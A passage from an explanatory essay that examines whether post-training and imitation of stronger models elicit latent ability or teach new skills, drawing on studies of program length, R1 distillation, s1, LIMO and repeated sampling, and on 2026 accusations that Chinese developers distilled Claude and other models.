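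Accuracy kept rising long after the format had stopped improving. This main pattern doesn't depend on those correlations, and it is good evidence against the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance on any task.

### What a rising curve leaves open

The power law is much weaker evidence about where the extra accuracy came from. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right with probability $r$, so it solves a share $r^5$ of such problems. If training raises $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 33% to 59%, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Teaching it a series of new procedures could produce the same curve. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

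The gain from extra data also depends slightly on the size of the base model. Going from 100 to 1,000 maths examples raises the fitted score by about 13 points for Llama 3 8B and 15 for the 70B version. The larger gain for the model with stronger pretraining fits the view that post-training elicits existing capability, but a stronger model might also learn new things faster.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the general point that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate eliciting from teaching. Both can start from the same score and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much usable information the model takes from its training data:

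$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Both are in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose two models each train on ten examples, and in both the loss falls from 5 bits to 1. In the first model, it drops to 1 after a single example, so the sum is 4 bits. In the second, it falls by 0.4 bits after each example, so the sum is 22 bits. The second model had to take in far more information, even though both started and finished at the same loss.

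*Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits a capability, a few bits in one example can be enough to unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. A hundred parameters are too few to encode a skill such as arithmetic, so results like these are strong evidence for elicitation where they occur. However, the number of bits can depend on the training method as well as the model.

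### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count bits, but they count the length of a complete program. Let $T$ be a task, consisting of a distribution of questions and a rule for scoring answers, and let $\delta$ be a target score. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P) \geq \delta\}$$

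A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to include everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be enormous. If the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ for free, it may be much shorter:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a short program only when a pretrained model is given. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting a cutoff for "short".

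This version leaves out the original hypothesis's claim about formats. A short program can encode a new procedure as easily as a new layout. For example, the rule for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius takes a few dozen characters. Low complexity therefore means that the model needed little new information, which may or may not have been about style.

Three familiar ways of adapting a model each become a kind of program:

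| Method | What the program stores | What it does when run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Adapter | Trained LoRA weights | Attaches them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | Compressed examples, sometimes with instructions | Puts them before each question |

The model itself does the compression. Encoding a token with probability $p$ under the model takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the fine-tuning loss in different units. Highly predictable text therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, which comes mostly from tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

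The length also includes the Python script, but not public software libraries or the work of finding the program. Even if an adapter was trained on 395,000 maths examples, only its weights count toward the length.

### School arithmetic in 545 bytes

The group tested three open models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%.

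Most of those bytes probably weren't specific to maths. The shortest programs were mainly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, only 654 bits (82 bytes) were left for the compressed examples. That is enough to store about 100 two-digit answers, far fewer than the number of problems the model solved. So the program can't have worked by storing answers, and nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights.

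Longer programs added much less. A program 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), raised the same model's score by 6 points to 78.4%.

The picture changes when the target is the best score a model can reach. These are the results for pretrained models:

| Model | Test | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits (625 KB) |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) |
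| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 KB) made little difference to scores. For Olmo3, this threshold is 500 times lower than before post-training on GSM8K and 2,500 times lower on IFEval. Scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets a short program reach it.

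All of these lengths are upper bounds. No procedure can compute the true minimum for every task, so a shorter program may always exist. The SmolLM3 figure, for example, is a loose bound. Fifty billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, is about the size of a full copy of the model, with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each. But the maths data used to train that copy is only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. The size of the copy is therefore a poor measure of how much SmolLM3 had to learn.

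The comparison before and after post-training is also confounded, as the group acknowledges. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may partly explain why the lengths fell so sharply. The group added translation and a logical inference test as a check, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval.

Mid-training may also account for some of the change. The pretrained versions appear to come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used only 37.5 billion, so some of its 24-point gain may come from additional pretraining.

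### Two meanings of "superficial"

Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, because scores kept rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this conclusion assumes the hypothesis claims more than it does. A model can contain most of what a task requires and still need a lot more information to reach its highest score, which is why their definition includes the target $\delta$. Their largest programs didn't raise Olmo3 32B's score much beyond 78.4%, and they suggest that a higher score may take considerably more information.

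The two sets of results are compatible. The 395,000 maths examples compress to about 76 bits each on average, so 100 examples would take about 1 kilobyte and 10,000 about 95 kilobytes. (The first few would take more bits each, before the model had adapted to them.) Both amounts are tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3 7B's pretraining, but the difference between them can still change a test score by many points. However, with no agreed cutoff for a short program or a high score, it is hard to say what result would refute the new version.

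Their other reply concerns *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, in which Chen, Perin and colleagues defined superficial knowledge by its location in the network. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token, and trained that layer to match the probabilities of Meta's chat version. This training can change which token the model outputs, but not the processing before the last layer.

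| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B with new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

Across the two model sizes, the new last layer recovered 58% of the gain in maths, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and all of the gain in safety. One maths problem was to find the cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added the three prices per dozen and got $203. With the new last layer, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues took the remaining error as a sign that maths also needs deeper knowledge, which restyling can't supply.

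The example also shows why "restyling" is a misleading name for what the last layer did. The last layer elicited a sound method from a model that had used a wrong one, which is more than a change of style.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that superficial knowledge need not fit in the last layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with their others. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million parameters, or 262 megabytes at 16 bits each, whereas a prompt of a few hundred bytes can affect the processing in every layer. How deep a change reaches into the network therefore doesn't determine how much information it contains, and the amount of information seems the better measure of what post-training adds. The last-layer test still gives a useful lower limit on how much of the chat model's gain the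 base model could already support.

### What the measure predicts about imitation

For an imitator, the quantity that matters is $C(T_\delta \mid \theta_S)$, where $\theta_S$ stands for the student's weights before it sees any of the teacher's answers. Gudibande and colleagues didn't measure it for their students, but it makes predictions that an experiment could check:

| Test | If the complexity is low | If the complexity is high |
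|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on a few of the teacher's answers | Large gain, then little more | Small gain |
| Use a good prompt instead | Nearly as good | Much worse |
| Switch to another source of correct answers | Similar result | Result depends on whether they contain what the student lacks |

LLaMA seemed to need little post-training for Natural Questions, since five examples in the prompt helped about as much as fine-tuning on 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers. An experiment by Chen, Perin and colleagues is also consistent with a small requirement. They used the 7B chat model to learn a simple correction to next-token scores, then applied it to the 7B and 13B base models. GSM8K scores rose by 7.4 points for the 7B model and 10.2 for the 13B model. Because the correction was the same, the larger gain must reflect something the 13B model already had.

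Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a post-trained reasoning version of Olmo3 32B as the teacher for their IFEval data. It answered about 15,000 prompts ten times each, and they kept the correct answers. Training on such data let the pretrained 7B model reach 68.5% on IFEval using about 3 megabytes. A modest amount of filtered teacher output was therefore enough for this kind of instruction following.

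The measure also suggests that the Berkeley student models didn't fail because they had too little data overall. If LLaMA needed an average of 1 bit per token to encode ChatGPT's answers, the largest imitation set held about 150 million bits, 30 times what Olmo3 7B needed for its best GSM8K score. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. But most of that information would have been about the particular emails, stories and programs that users had asked for, and little of it would have helped with school maths.

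Facts are different because they rarely follow from a shared rule. Picking out one name from a million takes about 20 bits, and learning one such fact doesn't reduce the bits needed for the next. A million such facts would take about 2.5 megabytes, however well the student model reasons, so a small set of examples can't supply them.

A short program may also be hard for a particular training method to find. The five tables of random digits in Tang and Yang's experiment contain 500 entries, or about 1,660 bits, less than half the length of the arithmetic program above. The students learned few of the entries through on-policy distillation, although the teacher had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning.

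## Whether imitation can transfer reasoning

In 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's finished replies made modest gains, or none, on tests with known answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on the long reasoning traces of its own model, R1, and the best of them came close to R1 on competition mathematics. This result is the strongest evidence against the view that imitation transfers only style.

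### R1's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without any worked solutions to copy. The company started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. The R1 model came from a longer version of this training that also made the traces easier to read.

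DeepSeek then generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning. Although R1's weights are public, these models learned only from its text, as they would if they were imitating a proprietary model. For comparison, DeepSeek trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science.

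| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, own reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1's output | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the untrained base model at 16.8 on AIME, 70.1 on MATH-500 and 34.9 on GPQA Diamond. Imitation closed 89% of the gap to R1 on both maths tests and 74% on GPQA. These shares are approximate because the base model's and R1's scores come from different laboratories, but they are far above the 9% to 27% that ShareGPT data closed for LLaMA-13B in 2023.

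The comparison shows that a small model can gain more from a strong teacher's solutions than from its own trial and error, if the teacher already exists. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion and added that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison does not include the cost of training the teacher, R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters.

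The gains were also uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved at maths far more than its general ability would suggest. It scored 28.9 on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3, but trailed GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (33.8 to 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9).

### Results from about 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and paired them with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. A later version, s1.1, used R1's traces instead of Gemini's.

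The student's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2024, from 84.0 to 92.6 on MATH-500 and from 49.0 to 56.6 on GPQA Diamond. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 on AIME, or one more problem solved. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

LIMO's 817 examples produced a similar jump on AIME. This is a less pure case of imitation, because Ye, Huang and colleagues used solutions by human experts as well as by R1 and other models. They kept only solutions with correct answers, then picked those with the most thoroughly explained and checked steps. Training on LIMO raised the student model's average over ten tests from 49.9 to 72.8. The same student did much worse with larger, less selective datasets, averaging 58.3 after training on 114,000 examples written by R1 and 32.3 after training on 100,000 ordinary worked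 solutions.

The sizes of the gains in these two studies shouldn't be compared. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the AIME scores they report for it before further training differ by ten points.

### What changed after 2023

The base models had improved greatly, and an older Qwen model trained on LIMO's examples did far worse than a newer one trained on the same examples. This much agrees with the Berkeley advice to build better base models.

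Imitators could also check answers to maths and programming problems and discard the teacher's mistakes, whereas the Berkeley team had no practical way to verify 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation. But checking matters less than one might expect. A model grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training set correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Hu, Lu and colleagues kept all of R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that were wrong, and their student model still scored 61.2 on AIME 2024.

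The most important change seems to be that student models could now be trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, come closest to a controlled test of this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. Each answer had a long passage of reasoning followed by a solution with a step-by-step explanation. Training on the whole answers raised the student's average over four maths tests from 56.7 to 66.3, while training on the solutions alone lowered it from 56.7 to 49.5.

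Anyone imitating ChatGPT in 2023 had only its finished replies, which are equivalent to the tidy solutions. If finished replies can make a student model worse at maths even when they are all correct and come from a reasoning model, the flat curves in the Berkeley study are less surprising. The parallel isn't exact, because this student was already a capable assistant and so had more ability to lose than LLaMA did.

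These studies all focus on problems with short, checkable answers, so they are much closer to task-specific imitation than to copying everything a teacher can do. The Berkeley paper predicted that imitation would work best on narrow tasks, but it did not predict such a large gain on such a hard task, or from so few examples.

### Whether a reasoning pattern is style or skill

A trace full of "wait" and "let me check that" has an obvious style, and a student might copy the hesitations without learning when to hesitate. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by damaging the 4,618 traces in different ways and training a new student on each version. The last column shows how much of the original 9.6-point gain survived:

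$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score} - 56.7}{66.3 - 56.7}$$

| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 78% |
| Only traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 | 67% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −6% |
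| Every digit replaced at random | 2.7 | Far below the start |

Shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain, even though the vocabulary, tone and length stayed the same. The paper concludes that content matters very little compared with structure.

The paper's claim about structure is convincing, but I'm more cautious about its claim about content. The paper treats a loss of about three points as small, though it is a third of the student model's total gain. The tests are small enough that one AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain dozens of correct steps.

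The digits need a different explanation, because the student coped with 70% corruption and collapsed at 100%. Suppose each digit is one token and the group replaces a share $c$ of them with random digits. The right digit then appears with frequency

$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{10}$$

and each wrong digit with frequency $c/10$. At $c = 0.7$, that is 37% for the right digit and 7% for each wrong one, so a student that writes the likeliest digit would still calculate correctly. At $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally frequent and the training data favours none of them. The student may have survived heavy corruption because the data still pointed to the right content on average, and not because content is unimportant.

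Shuffling the steps lowers accuracy, so their order isn't style under the earlier definition. It counts as a skill because a student has to learn a procedure, checking doubtful results and trying a new approach when one fails, and apply it to problems it hasn't seen.

A student model can still learn the style of reasoning without the skill. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps from the training data, the resulting student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5. The Berkeley study found the same failure in models that imitated an older style of output.

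The keywords themselves matter somewhat. When Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked their student from producing words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", its AIME score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, but it kept three quarters of its gain over the base model. In one example, the student switched into Chinese to express the same doubts. In s1, replacing the end of the trace with "Wait" twice, so that the model had to continue, raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 53.3, a gain of one problem out of 30. Using "Hmm" instead made no difference.

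Reasoning can be good without looking reflective. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on two sets of correct solutions to the same training problems. One set came from the model itself, and the other came from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning.

| Source of the correct solutions | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
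|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| The version trained by reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 74.2 |

The second student nearly matched its teacher, which scored 74.8. Yet the teacher's solutions were no longer than the base model's and used words like "wait" less often. Something in those solutions produced an eleven-point gain that the usual surface measures, length and the frequency of such words, don't detect.

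### Whether the ability is new

Even when a student model seems to gain a skill, it may already have had that skill and seldom used it. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed their model to plenty of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability, which they compare with the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the s1 result. The small number of examples is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it, because a thousand demonstrations might well be enough to teach something as simple as "check your result and try another method if it fails" from scratch.

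Repeated sampling offers a more direct test. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model's accuracy is the share of problems it solves when given one attempt at each. The share it solves at least once in hundreds of attempts, which I'll call its coverage, shows how many problems it can solve at all. Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable should raise accuracy without changing coverage.

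Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern, and sometimes a worse one, in models trained by reinforcement learning. These models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and maths test, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the group read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view of reinforcement learning, so this part of the dispute is still open.

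Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the student DeepSeek made by training that model on R1's output. The student stayed well ahead however many attempts the two models were given. From this single pair of models, the researchers concluded that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher and expand the range of problems it can solve.

Kim and colleagues asked what had produced the expansion. They compared a 1.5B base model with two students of the same size, DeepSeek's R1-trained student and one they trained themselves. For their own, they sampled 256 answers from the base model to each of 7,500 problems and discarded every problem it never solved. They then fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct QwQ-32B solutions to each remaining problem. Their student was therefore trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but only on problems the base model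 could already solve.

This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its coverage didn't improve, and it did worse on the hardest problems. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, this student failed to solve seven, and DeepSeek's student failed to solve two. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7%, and no more when given 512 attempts.

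Kim and colleagues conclude that imitation expands coverage only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment supports a less specific conclusion, because DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples from a different teacher, while their own student had at most 30,000, with the hardest problems removed by design. What they call knowledge could also include mathematical techniques, which are skills. The 2026 experiments with artificial tables found that skills transferred more easily than facts, at least by on-policy distillation. The difference in coverage on AIME 2025 is also just four problems.

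The study by Hu, Lu and colleagues suggests why a student model might need a teacher even for behaviors it already has. They compared their student, trained on 920 solutions by R1, with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, eight attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
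| Base model | | 16.8 | 46.9 | 1.9 |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 5.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9 | 65.9 | 20.9 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 71.3 | 13.8 |
| Trained on R1's solutions | 920 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 34.6 |

HMMT is a harder school competition. The student's training set included past AIME problems, which closely resembled one of the tests, though some of the reinforcement-learning sets included such problems too.

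The base model and DAPO mostly worked through a problem in a fixed order and almost never used the word "alternatively". The student often changed approach and questioned its own progress, as R1 does. Reinforcement learning can reward a habit only when the model happens to produce it, whereas the student's 920 demonstrations already contained it.

Yue and colleagues found long, reflective solutions among 2,048 samples from a base model on the hardest AIME problems, so this ability may not be new. Suppose a base model reasons its way to a solution once in a thousand attempts. A researcher who draws 256 samples has a 23% chance of seeing such a solution, and would probably call the ability missing. With 2,048 samples the chance rises to 87%, and the researcher would probably call the ability latent. Whether researchers describe an ability as "elicited" or "new" therefore depends partly on how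 many samples they draw from the base model.

A base model might also be able to reason because its pretraining data included other models' reasoning traces. To rule this out, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first commercial reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the official assistant version. So at least some base models can develop longer reasoning without such traces in their pretraining data.

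I think s1 and LIMO mostly trained their models to use more often a way of working that they already used occasionally. Both depended heavily on a strong base model, and Kim and colleagues got a similar effect from problems that their student could already solve. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples probably added abilities as well, since coverage grew in both pairs of models that researchers tested. Neither s1 nor LIMO reports coverage over hundreds of attempts, which is the obvious thing to measure next.

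### Students too small for the lesson

A small student model can learn less from better demonstrations than from weaker ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten assistants on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another used solutions from two ordinary Qwen assistants, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They scored each student by its average over five maths tests.

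| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Training on long traces rather than short solutions hurt the three smallest students and helped the largest by almost 14 points. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. The smaller teacher was clearly better only for the 0.5B student, and the two teachers worked about equally well for the 1.5B and 3B students.

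Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow elaborate traces. In support, they report that a 1.5B model specialised in maths had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. Training on a mix of one long trace to every four short solutions raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

Small models can learn from long reasoning traces. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, trained on traces from R1, scored 83.9 on MATH-500. A small general model trained on a few thousand traces is in a much worse position, because DeepSeek's student started from a maths model and had more than a hundred times as many examples. Many people who want to imitate a large model cheaply would have only a small general model and a few thousand traces.

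### Effort in the wrong places

A student model that gets the right answers may not have learned when a problem needs long thought. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems, which included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes. The Chinese phrase for mimicry in the title refers to a man who copied the way people walked in Handan and forgot how to walk himself.

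| Models | Correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students trained on R1's output | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six assistants of the same size and family | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students were more accurate than the comparison models, but they distributed their effort less like people and used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu, Peng and colleagues blame the training loss, which weights filler and decisive steps equally, so a student learns how long a trace should be but not why.

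The contrast in the title is sharper than these results support. A student that reasons at length about the wrong problems but gets more answers right has done more than mimic its teacher, and human response time is only one possible standard for judging how well a model allocates effort. The study also did not always compare students with the models they were trained from. For example, DeepSeek built its 7B student from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, but the study compared it with the assistant version.

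There is also evidence that larger students adjust the length of their responses to difficulty. The 32B student that Hu, Lu and colleagues trained averaged 4,239 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,609 on the much harder HMMT. These averages show adjustment between tests, not between individual problems, so both findings could be true.

Reinforcement learning after imitation might correct misplaced effort, because it rewards the student's own successful attempts. DeepSeek left that stage out for R1's students to show what imitation could do alone, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Hu, Lu and colleagues expect the same, because a student that already tries several approaches provides more for reinforcement learning to select from.

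## How much of a rival model's ability comes from imitation

DeepSeek could measure how much R1's outputs improved the models trained on them because it had the base models, the training data and the resulting models. Nobody outside a company has all three for that company's models. In 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of training rival models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They offered substantial evidence that this had happened, but very little about how much it had helped.

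### The missing experiment

The contribution of imitation is the difference between the model a developer built and the one it would have built without the teacher. Let $S$ be the finished model's score on some test, $b$ the base model, $k$ the compute, $T$ the teacher's outputs and $D$ all the other training data:

$$\text{contribution} = S(b, k, D + T) - S(b, k, D)$$

Both runs get the same total compute, so the second run replaces training on $T$ with other training that uses the same amount of compute. Both runs must also start from a base model that has not yet been trained on the teacher's outputs. Some developers add synthetic text in mid-training or earlier, and starting from a model already trained on it would hide part of the effect.

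A developer that lost access to Claude would look for a substitute, such as paid experts or an open model, so its loss would be smaller than the formula gives. This smaller loss matters more than the formula's figure to a government deciding whether to block access. Imitation may also save time or money. For example, it could save a company a year of work without changing its final score.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the same experiment of training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders don't have the starting model or either dataset, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if someone ran the experiment, the result might not apply to the next generation of models.

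*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests imitation on a small scale. It fine-tunes the open model Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces from three commercial models and compares the results with training on questions and answers alone.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
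| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces added about 50 points over the second row on school arithmetic, but only 1 to 5 on the harder MATH problems. Neither control used worked solutions written by people, so any source of written steps might have produced much of the arithmetic gain. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model are also a poor guide to how much a company with its own large model would gain.

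Measuring how similar two models are can't replace this experiment, because a student model can pick up its teacher's habits without becoming more accurate. Counting queries can't replace it either, because LIMO's few hundred selected examples helped a student more than far larger datasets did.

### Counting exchanges with Claude

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Distillation is authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the provider's terms. A student model would learn the same things from the same answers with or without permission. The brief lists the abilities that copiers seek, such as scientific reasoning and coding, but doesn't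 measure how much of each a student gains.

Anthropic published its accusations on the same day, 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic later attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks between April and June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

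Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated the amount of text involved in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. Applying that assumption to all four companies gives:

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
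| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's group fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens, and CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1 was fine-tuned on 6.4 billion. If the February total were split equally three ways, each share would be 8 to 21 times R1's figure. That is about one order of magnitude larger, though CNAS argues that it is larger "by orders of magnitude". The actual split was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share comes to less than R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on the company's next model, but thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

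Token counts are still a crude measure, because developers use strong models to clean existing data or grade a student model's attempts, which can take many tokens and produce little text to train on. Lambert adds that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model unexpectedly worse.

Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that Moonshot and MiniMax used its models. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the newest outputs, but we can't tell from this what it gained from them. Anthropic states that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no comparison that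 would support this.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells access to Claude and the accused developers offer competing models. It also uses the claim to defend export controls on advanced chips, arguing that progress made by copying doesn't show that the controls have failed. The exchange counts could still be correct, but Anthropic sees only the requests, not their effect on the rival models. The accused developers could measure that effect, but they have reasons to play it down.

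### The case made in Washington

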